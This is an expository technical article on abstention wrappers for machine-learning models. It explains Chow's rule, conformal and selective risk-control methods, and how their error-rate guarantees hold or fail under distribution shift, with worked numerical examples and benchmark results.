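# Refusal wrappers for machine-learning models and their correctness guarantees on non-i.i.d. data

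## What a refusing wrapper does and what it can promise

A refusal wrapper is an algorithm that decides, for each input, whether to pass on or withhold the prediction of a trained machine-learning model, called the base model. The base model itself makes a prediction for every input. Refusing makes sense when something better than a guess is available. For example, a doctor can order another test, or a small sensor can call a larger model. The user receives fewer predictions, but no more than a chosen share of them, called the target error rate ε, should be wrong.

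Chow (1957) studied refusal for machines that read printed characters, and later work uses the names selective classification, abstention and the reject option. Most of the guarantees assume that the inputs are drawn independently from the same fixed distribution as the data used to set up the wrapper. Real data streams drift, and some come from people who want the system to fail. How much of a guarantee still holds under these conditions depends on its exact terms, which require some vocabulary to state.

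### One round of the protocol

One example is a question-answering service built on a language model, much like the one that Lee, Jung and Park (2025) study in *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback*. The service runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. A user's question arrives.
2. The language model drafts an answer, usually with a confidence score attached.
3. The wrapper sends the draft or replies "I don't know".
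4. Some feedback follows, such as a thumbs-up or a thumbs-down, and the wrapper may use it from the next round on.

The wrapper must decide whether to answer before it receives feedback on whether the draft is right. This decision may be random. In *SafePredict* (Kocak, Ramirez and colleagues, 2017), the wrapper sets a probability of answering in each round and answers with that probability. Other wrappers skip the fourth step and fix a confidence threshold once, on a calibration set (labelled examples kept out of the base model's training).

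Two numbers describe the result. The answer rate, also called coverage or efficiency, is the share of inputs that get an answer. The error rate among answers, or selective risk, is the share of answers that are wrong. If 1,000 questions arrive and the service answers 600 of them, 30 wrongly, the answer rate is 60% and the error rate among answers is 5%, but only 3% of inputs get a wrong answer. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) expresses the error rate among answers as the share of inputs that get a wrong answer divided by the answer rate, which here is 0.03/0.6 = 0.05.

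Confusing the two rates can hide a high error rate among answers. Suppose the service sent only 50 answers and 30 of them were wrong. Wrong answers per input would still be 3%, but 60% of the answers sent would be wrong. A wrapper can always lower the per-input rate by refusing more, no matter what it refuses, but the error rate among answers falls only if it refuses the right inputs. It therefore matters which rate a guarantee covers, since some methods control the per-input rate, which is easier. Lee and colleagues point to one such method in earlier work on abstaining language models.

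It helps to keep the target as a running account. The error rate among answers is at most ε exactly when

(wrong answers) − ε × (all answers) ≤ 0.

Each wrong answer adds 1 − ε to this total, each right answer subtracts ε, and a refusal changes nothing. At ε = 5%, one wrong answer offsets nineteen right ones. A wrapper that has never answered has an error rate of 0/0, which Lee and colleagues set to ε by convention.

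### Chow's rule

Suppose we knew the probability p that each drafted answer is right. Let a wrong answer incur a loss of 1 and a refusal a loss of κ, between 0 and 1. Answering then has an expected loss of 1 − p and refusing has a loss of κ, so the policy with the lowest expected loss is to answer when p is at least 1 − κ and refuse otherwise. This is Chow's rule, as Kocak and colleagues present it in a talk on their method. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) works through the case of κ = 0.2 with two possible labels. The threshold is then 0.8, so the rule is to answer whether the more likely label has probability 0.88 or 0.96.

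Some users have a target error rate instead of a value for κ. For them, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) proved in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that a threshold is again optimal. Of all the rules that keep the error rate among answers at or below the target, the one that answers most often refuses inputs whose probability of error is above a threshold and tosses a coin for inputs exactly on it. Intuitively, if a rule answers some risky inputs while refusing an equal share of safer ones, swapping them lowers the errors without changing the answer rate.

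The threshold is at or above the target, sometimes far above it. In one example, half of all questions have a 1% chance of a wrong draft, 30% have an 8% chance, the remaining 20% have a 40% chance, and the target ε is 5%. Answering everything except the hardest questions gives an error rate of about 3.6%. The optimal rule also answers about 16% of the hardest questions, chosen at random, which brings the error rate up to 5% and the answer rate from 80% to about 83%. Because the target limits only the average error rate, some users get answers with a 40% chance of being wrong.

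All of this requires the true probabilities. Chow's 1957 paper took the relevant statistics as given, which is reasonable for printed characters of known style and noise but few other problems. Kocak and colleagues observe that estimating a distribution over complex, high-dimensional data can be harder than the classification task, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) raises the same difficulty for deep networks. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and refusals when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate.

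Practitioners instead use a threshold rule, which needs only a score that ranks inputs from likely right to likely wrong and a cut-off estimated from data. Both parts can fail. In *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, Rabanser and Papernot (2025) treat poor ranking as a separate source of loss. They find that the usual repair, rescaling the scores to match the actual probability of being right, helps little because it rarely changes the ranking. Conformal calibration and related methods estimate the cut-off from labelled examples, and it is the part that goes out of date when the data change.

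### Where the inputs come from

Data are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) when each example is drawn independently from one fixed distribution, as when the service picks every question at random, with replacement, from the same log. Data are exchangeable, a weaker condition, when reordering them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. If the service instead shuffles a pool of 10,000 questions and draws them one at a time, the questions are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because no question can come up twice. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, stress that conformal methods need only exchangeability.

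Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution of the calibration data and that of the data encountered in use. Lee and colleagues create a shift by giving their system trivia questions and then switching to a harder collection. Shifts can also arise unintentionally. *ShiftGuard* (2026) notes that an image classifier's accuracy can change on a new test set even when the set was collected by nominally the same process.

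Covariate shift is the special case in which the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input does not. For example, more medical questions may arrive than before, while the right answer to each question stays the same. An election that changes the right answer to "Who is the prime minister?" is a different kind of shift, and a method built for covariate shift does not protect against it. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) concludes from a line of hardness results that a guarantee under arbitrary shift requires either assuming some structure or declining to answer some inputs.

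The most pessimistic model makes no probabilistic assumptions about the data and lets an adversary choose the sequence. An oblivious adversary fixes every question and every correct answer before the first round. An adaptive adversary, as defined in *Private Learning Implies Online Learning* (2019), picks each new question and its correct answer after seeing what the system did before. For example, a user might notice which topics the service gets wrong and keep returning to them. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) makes explicit that if the wrapper randomises, such an adversary may know all the past coin tosses but not the current one. If the wrapper doesn't randomise, anyone who knows its code can compute its next decision and arrange for the base model to be wrong exactly when the wrapper answers. The wrapper can then avoid errors only by not answering.

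Proofs against adversaries often work through regret, the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed choice in hindsight. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (Arora, Dekel and Tewari, 2012) shows that this comparison can mislead when the adversary adapts. In its example, if the player opens with a particular move, the adversary assigns the maximum loss in every later round, whatever the player does. The player's regret is zero because every fixed choice would have done equally badly in those later rounds, yet a player who had opened differently would have lost nothing. The same problem affects claims that a wrapper refuses hardly more often than the best fixed threshold, but not bounds on the error rate among answers, because those count errors on the sequence that actually occurred.

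### What the wrapper learns afterwards

Under full feedback, the wrapper receives the true label after every round, including rounds in which it refused. For example, an editor might eventually write up the correct answer to every question the service received. Under answered-only feedback, the wrapper receives feedback on a draft only if it sent the draft, as with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. A thumbs-down does not reveal the right answer, but the wrapper needs only feedback on whether the base model was wrong.

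In other settings, the label arrives only after a refusal. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) considers a battery-powered device that can refuse a hard input by passing it to an accurate model in the cloud, which then provides the label. If the device never refuses, it gets no information about its mistakes. With answered-only feedback, a service that has stopped answering instead gets no evidence that its base model has improved. Gangrade and colleagues say it is unclear what results for one case imply for the other.

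### Three kinds of promise

"The error rate among answers stays below 5%" can mean at least three things, and the differences matter more than the similar wording suggests.

The weakest reading for i.i.d. data is a promise on average over random draws. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) writes it as

P(prediction wrong | wrapper answers) ≤ ε,

where the probability covers the calibration set, the new input and its label all at once. The trouble is that a user has one calibration set, not a distribution of them. If half of all possible calibration sets lead to a threshold with a 1% error rate and the other half to one with 9%, at equal answer rates, the average is 5% and the promise holds. Half of the users live with 9% all the same.

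A high-probability guarantee fixes this by adding a second small number, δ. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration set, the resulting threshold keeps the error rate on future inputs at or below ε. With δ = 0.05, at most one calibration set in twenty leads to a threshold that misses the target. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) contrasts this guarantee, which selective prediction usually aims for, with the average guarantee that conformal risk control provides. The high-probability guarantee tends to make the wrapper refuse more often, because the threshold needs a safety margin. Both guarantees require new inputs to resemble the calibration data, and neither bounds the error rate after an arbitrary shift.

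The long-run promise doesn't apply to the next input in particular, but it requires no assumptions about the data. Kocak and colleagues call a wrapper valid if, on every sequence, the expected number of wrong answers divided by the expected number of answers is at most ε in the limit as the number of answers grows. These expectations are only over the wrapper's own random choices, so the promise can hold even when the base model is very inaccurate and an adversary chooses the inputs.

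The long-run promise applies only as the number of answers grows, so a wrapper that soon stops answering for good keeps it trivially. This is why the answer rate has to appear next to the promise. Answering rarely also weakens many bounds. Suppose a proof limits the running account from earlier to the square root of the number of inputs, which is 1,000 after a million inputs. If the service answered half of them, the error rate can exceed the target by at most 0.2 percentage points. If it answered only 2,000, the same bound permits an excess of 50 percentage points.

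### Errors that nothing predicts

Two limits apply to every wrapper. For the first, suppose that each of the base model's predictions is wrong with probability q > ε, independently of everything the wrapper can observe.

In each round, the wrapper sets its probability of answering, w, using past and current inputs, predictions and scores, along with earlier feedback. Given this information, the current prediction is still wrong with probability q, so the wrapper sends a wrong answer with probability w × q. Summing over all rounds and taking expectations shows that the expected number of wrong answers is q times the expected number of answers, however often the wrapper answers.

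The claim is exact for this ratio of two expectations, the form Kocak and colleagues use, but it can fail for the average of the error rates of individual runs. Suppose q is one half, and a wrapper answers once, stops if it was right, and otherwise answers exactly once more. A run's error rate is then 0 with probability one half, 50% with probability one quarter and 100% with probability one quarter, which averages 37.5%. But the wrapper gives 1.5 answers on average, of which 0.75 are wrong, so the ratio of expectations is still one half. Stopping after a right answer lowers the average error rate per run without making any answer more reliable.

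If the wrapper keeps answering forever, its error rate converges to q by the law of large numbers. Because q is above the target, this violates the long-run promise. A wrapper that is valid on all data can therefore give only finitely many answers on data like these.

Real errors are rarely this uniform, but a milder version of the limit applies widely. Rabanser and Papernot isolate the error that arises because the input does not determine the label, which no better model or score can remove. Refusal helps with this error only if the noise varies across inputs and the wrapper can detect the variation. If even the safest group of inputs it can distinguish has an 8% error rate, the wrapper can meet a 5% target only by refusing every input.

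### The first answer

The other limit concerns time. On arbitrary sequences, no wrapper that ever answers can guarantee the target after every round.

On any sequence where such a wrapper ever answers with positive probability, there is a first round in which it does so, and it has given no answers before that round. Suppose the correct label in that round is changed so that the base model's prediction is wrong. The wrapper decides before it sees the label, so its decision is unaffected. If it answers, its only answer so far is wrong, and its error rate among answers is 100%. Averaging over its coin tosses does not help, because the expected number of wrong answers through that round equals the expected number of answers.

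The wrapper also cannot first accumulate enough right answers to offset a wrong one. At ε = 5% it would need nineteen, and the adversary can cause an error on any of those attempts. Lee and colleagues therefore say that strict control "cannot generally be guaranteed" and aim for an excess that becomes negligible relative to the number of rounds.

Even on i.i.d. data, the first answer can be wrong, which makes the running error rate 100%. The average and high-probability guarantees still hold because they concern the probability of an error under a fixed distribution, not the running error rate. A guarantee on the running error rate for any sequence must allow some excess over the target, which shrinks as the wrapper gives more answers. In SafePredict, the wrapper of Kocak and colleagues, this excess shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the square root of the expected number of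 answers. If the constant were 1, the excess would be at most ten percentage points at 100 expected answers and one point at 10,000.

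## Confidence thresholds set on past data

A wrapper that answers whenever the base model's confidence reaches a fixed threshold can set that threshold on a calibration set as follows:

1. Run the base model on every calibration example and record its confidence and whether its prediction was right.
2. Sort the examples from most to least confident.
3. Go down the list counting answers and errors. For each possible threshold, this gives the error rate among answers on the calibration set.
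4. Choose the lowest threshold whose error rate, after some allowance for luck, is at most ε.
5. Keep that threshold for all new inputs.

The methods differ mainly in step 4. Suppose the question-answering service has 999 calibration questions, of which 400 score at or above some threshold, and ε is 5%. If the method makes no allowance for chance, the threshold passes when the base model made at most 20 errors on those 400. But a threshold with a true error rate of 6% would also pass on roughly one calibration set in four. Since the wrapper tries many thresholds and keeps the lowest one that passes, it tends to pick one whose error rate on the calibration set is below its true error rate.

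### A margin for luck

*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) added a margin large enough for a high-probability guarantee. In the simplest case, a single threshold is fixed in advance. If the data are i.i.d., each of the 400 answers to calibration questions is wrong independently with probability r, the threshold's true error rate among answers. The threshold passes only if, at r = ε, the probability of getting as few errors as were observed would be at most δ. A threshold with r > ε therefore passes with probability at most δ.

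A wrapper that tests several thresholds has to divide δ among them. Geifman and El-Yaniv search by repeatedly halving the sorted list, which takes about ten tests for 999 examples. With δ = 5%, each test gets 0.5%, and the threshold at which the model answers 400 examples passes only with 9 errors or fewer, an observed error rate of at most 2.25% for a target of 5%. Even with no errors, a threshold needs at least 104 answered examples to pass.

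More labels reduce the margin. With ten times as many calibration questions and 4,000 of them answered, the highest observed rate that passes is about 4.1%. But for a service with only a few hundred labels, the margin makes the wrapper refuse many more questions. Much of the later work tries to shrink the margin by accepting a guarantee that holds only on average over calibration sets.

### Conformal prediction sets

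Conformal prediction is the main source of such average guarantees. A conformal predictor returns a prediction set containing every label it cannot rule out, instead of a single label. Suppose the service's questions are multiple-choice. For each calibration question i, let the score sᵢ be one minus the probability the base model gives the right option, so a higher score means a larger error.

The user picks a miss rate α, the share of prediction sets that may leave out the right option. Let q be the k-th smallest of the n calibration scores, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. With 999 calibration questions and α = 5%, q is the 950th smallest score. The prediction set for a new question contains every option whose score is at most q.

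The proof that the set contains the right option often enough has three lines (ignoring ties):

1. The set contains the right option exactly when that option's score is among the k smallest of all n + 1 scores, counting the new one.
2. The new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1.
3. The set therefore contains the right option with probability k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α.

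The proof uses exchangeability only in line 2. If every order of the n + 1 questions is equally likely, the new question is no more likely than any other to have the highest score. The proof works for a base model of any accuracy, but the model must not have been trained on the calibration questions, because it would then fit them better than new ones.

Line 2 can fail without any visible change in the data. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* includes a dataset of simulated turbofan engines, with many sensor readings per engine, used to predict remaining life. For numerical predictions, the score is the size of the error, and the prediction set is an interval of width 2q centered on the prediction. When whole engines were held out for calibration, 95% intervals covered the true value for 96% of readings from new engines. When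 the calibration set was a random sample of readings, it shared engines with the training data, and coverage fell to 90% (78% in the worst band of remaining life). These intervals were also about a quarter narrower, so a user without labels from new engines would have preferred them to the valid ones.

### Answering only when the set holds one label

An obvious way to turn prediction sets into a refusal wrapper is to answer when the set contains exactly one label and refuse otherwise. However, α bounds a different quantity from the error rate among those answers.

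An answer is wrong only if the one-label set misses the true label, so the share of all inputs that get a wrong answer is at most α. Dividing by the answer rate gives

error rate among answers ≤ α / (share of one-label sets).

If 20% of the sets contain one label and α is 5%, the bound is 0.05/0.20 = 25%.

The bound is attainable. Suppose there are two labels, and on 20% of inputs the base model gives one label probability 0.99 and is wrong a quarter of the time. On the other 80% it gives each label 0.5. The true label's score is then 0.01 on 15% of inputs, 0.5 on 80% and 0.99 on 5%. With a large calibration set and α slightly above 5%, q is 0.5. The confident inputs get one-label sets and the others get both labels. These sets contain the true label 95% of the time, which meets the guarantee. The wrapper answers only the confident inputs, and 25% of its answers are wrong.

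Lowering α does not help in this case. Any value clearly below 5% raises q to 0.99, so every set contains both labels and the wrapper never answers. The base model is highly confident on the inputs where it makes errors that look avoidable, and the conformal guarantee allows all the misses to occur on those inputs.

### Calibrating on the accepted inputs only

If misses can be concentrated among the answered inputs, one remedy is to first choose which inputs to accept, then calibrate the prediction sets only on calibration examples that pass the same test. But this selection can destroy exchangeability. Suppose the wrapper accepts inputs at least as confident as the most confident calibration example. Exactly one calibration example passes, and any new input that passes is more confident than that example, so the two are not exchangeable.

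Xu, Guo and Wei (2026), in *Selective Conformal Risk Control*, prove that exchangeability survives if the selection rule treats all n + 1 inputs alike, including the new one. Swapping two accepted examples then leaves the accepted group unchanged, so within that group every order is still equally likely. Their first method, SCRC-T, works as follows:

1. Pool the new input's confidence with the n calibration confidences, and set the acceptance threshold so that at least a chosen share of the pool passes.
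2. If the new input does not pass, refuse it.
3. Otherwise, take the m calibration examples that passed and make the prediction sets just large enough that they miss at most (m + 1)α − 1 true labels.

Step 3 subtracts 1 to allow for a possible miss on the new input. At α = 5%, the rule needs at least 19 accepted calibration examples. Xu and colleagues give a slightly looser rule, which rounds (m + 1)α up to a whole number before subtracting 1. With m = 100 and α = 10%, that allows ten misses instead of nine, and the true miss rate can reach 11/101, or 10.9%. The error is small and disappears as m grows, but the exact guarantee needs the stricter count.

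Because step 1 uses the new input, SCRC-T has to repeat the calculation for every input. The second method, SCRC-I, sets both thresholds once from the calibration data. It does not keep exchangeability after selection, and instead adds margins for chance variation to the answer rate and to the misses. These margins require i.i.d. data, and the guarantee again holds with high probability.

Xu and colleagues tested both methods on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on over 35,000 retinal images that clinicians had graded for diabetic damage. They repeated each experiment 100 times with random sampling. With a target loss of 10% and at least 70% of CIFAR-10 images accepted, SCRC-I at δ = 5% had an observed loss of 9.6%. With 10,000 calibration images, the margins in its printed rule would alone push the observed loss below about 8%, so the experiments may have used a smaller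 correction than the proof requires.

The accepted CIFAR-10 images still got sets of about 2.45 labels on average, and the retinal images got sets of about 2.57 of the five grades. This is the method's main limitation for a refusal wrapper. The method can always reduce misses among accepted inputs by enlarging their sets, but a service that must give one answer can only choose which inputs to refuse.

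### A smaller margin for single answers

Wang, Aniri and colleagues (2025), in *LEC*, calibrate single answers directly, using the running account of wrong answers minus ε times all answers. The name stands for "linear expectation constraints". A threshold passes if, on the calibration set,

(wrong answers) − ε × (all answers) ≤ −1.

The wrapper uses the lowest confidence threshold that passes the rule and refuses every question if none does. A threshold that answers 400 of the 999 questions passes with up to 19 errors, compared with 9 under the high-probability method. A threshold with no errors passes with at least 20 answered questions, while the high-probability method requires 104.

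Wang and colleagues claim that, if the data are exchangeable, the probability that a prediction is wrong given that the wrapper answers is at most ε, on average over calibration sets. As stated, this cannot hold for every distribution. Suppose each prediction is wrong with probability 10%, whatever its confidence. A threshold passes if the twenty most confident calibration examples are all correct, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. If thresholds further down the list are also counted, about 18% of large calibration sets contain one that passes.

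Nothing predicts these errors, so whenever the wrapper answers, 10% of its answers are wrong, twice the target. A wider margin would only make the lucky calibration sets rarer, and any rule that answers for at least some calibration results has the same problem. The high-probability guarantee avoids this problem by allowing a bad threshold on a share δ of calibration sets.

The practical harm is probably modest when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On four question-answering benchmarks, some with images, Wang and colleagues found that the error rate among accepted answers stayed below the target at every level the models could reach. Their wrapper also accepted more correct answers than methods based on confidence bounds, by 9% on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. These results support using the smaller margin for models with informative scores, but they do not make the theorem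 valid for models without them.

### Averaging over batches with e-values

Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, call the error probability given an answer "difficult to control in finite sample" without assumptions about the data. Their method, SCoRE, handles a batch of new inputs together and controls a slightly different average:

the expected value of (wrong answers in the batch) / (answers in the batch),

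where a batch with no answers counts as zero. That convention makes the guarantee achievable, and it also weakens it. In the example with 10% errors that nothing predicts, a wrapper that refuses half of all batches entirely has an average of 5% and meets the target. A user who looks only at batches with answers still finds that 10% of them are wrong.

SCoRE computes an e-value for each new input, a non-negative number e where larger values favour answering. Let L be 1 if the prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. L × e must be at most 1 on average.

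A simple e-value for a threshold fixed in advance illustrates how this works. Inputs below the threshold get e = 0. Inputs at or above it get

e = (n + 1) / (1 + calibration errors at or above the threshold).

The product L × e is positive only when the new input is above the threshold and its prediction is wrong. In that case, the denominator equals the number of such errors among all n + 1 examples, and L × e is n + 1 times the new example's share of those errors. Every example has the same expected share because the examples are exchangeable. The shares add up to at most one, so each averages at most 1/(n + 1), and L × e averages at most 1.

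To decide which inputs to answer, a standard procedure for testing many hypotheses at once finds the largest group of inputs whose e-values are all at least

(batch size) / (ε × group size).

With 999 calibration questions and 19 errors above the threshold, e is 1,000/20 = 50. If 400 questions in a batch of 1,000 are above the threshold, the required value is 1,000/(0.05 × 400) = 50, and the wrapper answers all 400. If only 300 are above it, the required value is about 67, and the wrapper refuses the whole batch. Refusing makes sense because errors above the threshold make up about 2% of all inputs, so if the wrapper answered 30% of inputs, about 6.7% of its answers would be wrong, more than the 5% allowed.

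The bound holds because e × ε × (answers) / (batch size) must be at least 1 for every answered input. The share of answers that are wrong is therefore at most ε times the batch average of L × e. That average has an expected value of at most 1, so the expected share of wrong answers is at most ε.

Bai and Jin also offer a version for the per-input rate, in which the wrapper answers whenever e is at least 1/ε. This version suits a user with a fixed limit on total harm, while a service with a target for the answers it gives needs the batch version. In both versions, L can be any loss between 0 and 1, such as the distance between a generated radiology report and an expert's.

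### The same threshold on a different mix of inputs

A change in the mix of inputs is enough to break all of these guarantees, even if the base model, its scores and the right answers stay the same.

Suppose a service receives easy and hard questions. At its fixed threshold, it answers 90% of the easy ones and gets 2% of those answers wrong. It answers 40% of the hard ones and gets 20% of those answers wrong. The calibration set had nine easy questions for every hard one, but after a change in who uses the service, half of the questions are hard.

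| | 90% easy, 10% hard | 50% easy, 50% hard |
|---|---|---|
| Answer rate | 0.81 + 0.04 = 85% | 0.45 + 0.20 = 65% |
| Wrong answers per input | 0.0162 + 0.0080 = 2.42% | 0.0090 + 0.0400 = 4.90% |
| Error rate among answers | 2.8% | 7.5% |

The threshold comfortably meets a 5% target on the old mix but misses it on the new one, as it does whenever more than about 31% of questions are hard. The gap between 2.8% and 5% offered some protection, but only by accident, because the margins in the proofs allow for chance in the calibration sample, not for a change in the distribution that questions come from. The conformal proof fails at line 2 because a new question is now more likely than a calibration question to be hard and to have a high score.

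Only the threshold has failed here. The scores rank every question as before, and a higher threshold could restore the target if hard questions with higher confidence are more often right. The drop in the answer rate from 85% to 65% is visible without labels, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining answers are wrong. The wrapper can use unlabelled questions from the new mix to reweight the calibration set to match it, or adjust the threshold as new labels arrive.

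### Measured failures under shift

Real shifts often damage more than the threshold. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on "two moons", a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents. They sheared the test points, rotated them by 30 degrees or moved them sideways, and kept the original labels. They also tested classifiers on CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, and on Camelyon17, a cancer-detection dataset whose test images come from a different hospital system than the training images.

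For each test set, they plotted accuracy among answers at every possible answer rate and compared it with that of a perfect ordering, which accepts all correct predictions before any wrong one. The gap widened as the shifts grew more severe. As long as the answer rate is below the base model's overall accuracy, a perfect ordering makes no errors, so the gap is the error rate among answers. A service that kept its old answer rate would therefore make more errors.

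These curves show that the trade-off got worse after the shift, so a new threshold could meet the target only by refusing more inputs, if at all. Because the curves cover all thresholds, they do not show whether a threshold chosen before the shift would still meet its target. They also do not separate the effect of worse ranking from that of a less accurate base model.

Rabanser and Papernot ran a smaller experiment that resembles the example of easy and hard questions above. They gave Gemma 3 4B, a small language model from Google, questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU and measured how far it fell short of a perfect ordering, averaged over all answer rates. The shortfall was 0.107 on the full set, 0.018 on the easiest quarter of the questions and 0.316 on the noisiest quarter. Easiness and noise were judged by how far humans and language models agreed on the questions. On a stream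 made up mostly of the noisiest questions, raising the threshold would help far less than in the worked example, partly because some of the errors on them cannot be predicted from the question.

*Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* provides numbers for calibration fixed in advance. It compares 12 methods on seven public datasets, with five random seeds each, and measures how often 95% intervals contain the true value. This coverage rate differs from an error rate among answers, since 11 of the methods answer every input. But conformal intervals depend on a cut-off set on past data, which goes out of date in the same way as a refusal threshold.

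The conditions in each dataset change along a physical variable, such as age for concrete. Under the mild shift, older samples are more common in the test data than in the training data, but their age ranges overlap. Under the severe shift, the models train on concrete up to 28 days old and predict the strength of older concrete. The table gives average coverage over the seven datasets for three conformal methods and for a deep ensemble, which derives its intervals from five neural networks and has no conformal guarantee.

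| Method | No shift | Mild shift | Severe shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal (constant width) | 96% | 89% | 48% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 96% | 91% | 56% |
| Conformal Gaussian process | 96% | 94% | 75% |
| Deep ensemble | 96% | 91% | 60% |

Even under the mild shift, split conformal prediction covered only 79% of values in the worst subgroup, compared with 89% on average. For several datasets, that subgroup was the one furthest from the training data. The Gaussian process maintained coverage best under the severe shift, largely because its intervals grew to about two thirds of the full range of the target, which is often too wide to be useful.

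The benchmark also reports how well interval width tracks the size of the error, which helps to separate ranking from calibration. Under the severe shift, the deep ensemble's widths had a median rank correlation of 0.65 with its errors, although its intervals covered only 60% of values. The widths still largely ranked the inputs by error, but they were too narrow. A wrapper that refused the inputs with the widest intervals would still refuse many of those with the largest errors, and labels from the new conditions might be enough to reset its cut-off, though nobody tested this.

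For the methods based on decision trees, both parts were poor. The correlation was 0.22 to 0.23 for the two that predict quantiles, and a constant-width interval cannot rank inputs at all. Trees predict a constant beyond the range of their training data. On a dataset of simulated buildings, they were trained on glazing areas up to 25% and tested on predicting the heating load at 40%. Two of these models predicted an average of 22.8 kWh/m², the value they had learned at 25%, while the true average was 25.4. Tree-based intervals covered 2% to 4% of the true values. Conformal calibration made almost no difference because it widened the intervals by an amount suited to buildings with glazing areas up to 25%.

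Past data were also of little use for choosing a better model. When tuning improved a method's intervals on held-out data from the old conditions, it also tended to improve them on new data from the same conditions (rank correlation 0.33) and under the mild shift (0.40), but not under the severe shift (0.04).

The hardest failure to notice involved an air-quality sensor on an Italian road, calibrated before December 2004 and left running through the winter. On held-out hours from before December, four methods covered 93% to 97% of carbon monoxide readings. From December to March, in a run with one seed, monthly coverage was 69% to 74% for the Gaussian process and 86% to 93% for conformalised quantile regression. On any single measurement, at most 1.6% of the winter inputs were outside the earlier range. The winter weather and the ageing sensor changed the relation between the sensor's signals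 and the true concentration, which a check on the inputs alone can miss.

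## Using unlabelled inputs from the new distribution

A service usually receives new inputs long before anyone labels them. In the example of easy and hard questions, its operators can see that half of the questions are now hard without knowing which answers are right. They can then reweight the calibration set to match the new mix. They can also use PQ learning, which refuses to predict in regions where new inputs are common and the training data do not determine the right label.

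### Reweighting the calibration set

Each calibration example gets a weight equal to the density of its input under the new distribution divided by its density under the old one. Easy questions fell from 90% to 50% of the total, so each easy calibration question gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56. Hard questions rose from 10% to 50%, so each hard one gets a weight of 5.

Suppose the calibration set has 900 easy and 100 hard questions. At the service's threshold, the earlier error rates give the following counts.

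| | Answers | Wrong answers | Weight | Weighted answers | Weighted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 810 | 16.2 | 0.56 | 450 | 9 |
| Hard | 40 | 8 | 5 | 200 | 40 |
| Total | 850 | 24.2 | | 650 | 49 |

The unweighted error rate among answers is 2.8%. The weighted rate is 49/650, or 7.5%, which is the true rate on the new mix. The service can therefore detect without new labels that its threshold misses the 5% target, and it can check higher thresholds the same way. This works because multiplying by the density ratio turns an average over old inputs into an average over new ones.

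The correction costs precision. The weighted estimate depends heavily on just 40 answers to hard questions, and one more error among them would raise it by 0.8 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for the unweighted rate. Its standard error is about 2 points, twice what 1,000 labelled questions from the new mix would give. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, use a common rule of thumb for this loss:

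effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

The effective sample size here is 1,000²/2,778 = 360, or 36% of the original sample, so the margin for luck has to grow. The binomial test from the previous section no longer applies directly, because a hard error now counts nine times as much as an easy one.

The operator of a real service rarely knows the density ratio but can estimate it by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. In a pool with equal numbers of each, five of every six hard questions are new, so the odds that a hard question is new are 5 to 1 and its weight is 5.

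### The covariate-shift guarantee

Tibshirani and colleagues applied these weights to conformal prediction sets. Their version finds the cut-off q by adding up the examples' weights from the lowest score to the highest, with the new input last, until the sum reaches a share 1 − α of the total weight. If the new input's weight is more than α of the total, the set contains every label. With only 50 calibration questions, for instance, a new hard question would have about 5/55 of the weight, or 9%, so the set would contain every label at α = 5%.

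Only the proof's step about ranks changes. If one question is drawn from the old mix and one from the new, the old one is easy and the new one hard with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the reverse happens with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So when exactly one of the two is hard, it is the new one with probability 0.45/(0.45 + 0.05) = 0.9, which equals the hard question's share of the weight, 5/(5 + 0.56). In larger pools too, each example's probability of being the new one equals its share of the weight, so the new example's score is above the cut-off with probability at most α.

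Tibshirani and colleagues conclude that the weighted set contains the right label with probability at least 1 − α, on average over calibration sets. This requires i.i.d. calibration data and three further conditions:

1. The probability of each label given the input is the same as before.
2. Every kind of input that occurs under the new distribution also occurs under the old one.
3. The user knows the density ratio, at least up to a constant factor.

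*Training-Conditional Coverage Bounds under Covariate Shift* (2024) also assumes a known ratio. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) adds that in the standard setting the new distribution cannot depend on the calibration data. The threshold came from those data, so a user who finds the threshold and then sends questions just above it violates this condition.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. They created a shift by resampling the test points with known probabilities, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of values without the shift and 82.2% with it. Weighting by the true ratio raised coverage to 90.8%, although coverage varied more between splits. These results support the theorem when its conditions hold, but they don't include the error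 from estimating the ratio.

Weighted conformal prediction, like the ordinary version, does not limit the error rate among one-label sets. To control that rate, a wrapper has to apply the weights directly to its wrong answers and to the full set of its answers, as in the table.

### Shifts that leave the estimate at 7.5%

Suppose that, along with the change in mix, an election makes the base model wrong on another 10% of the easy questions it answers. The true error rate among answers rises to 14.5%. The election doesn't change the inputs, so the weights are still 0.56 and 5, and the weighted estimate is still 7.5%. The air-quality sensor in the previous section had the same problem.

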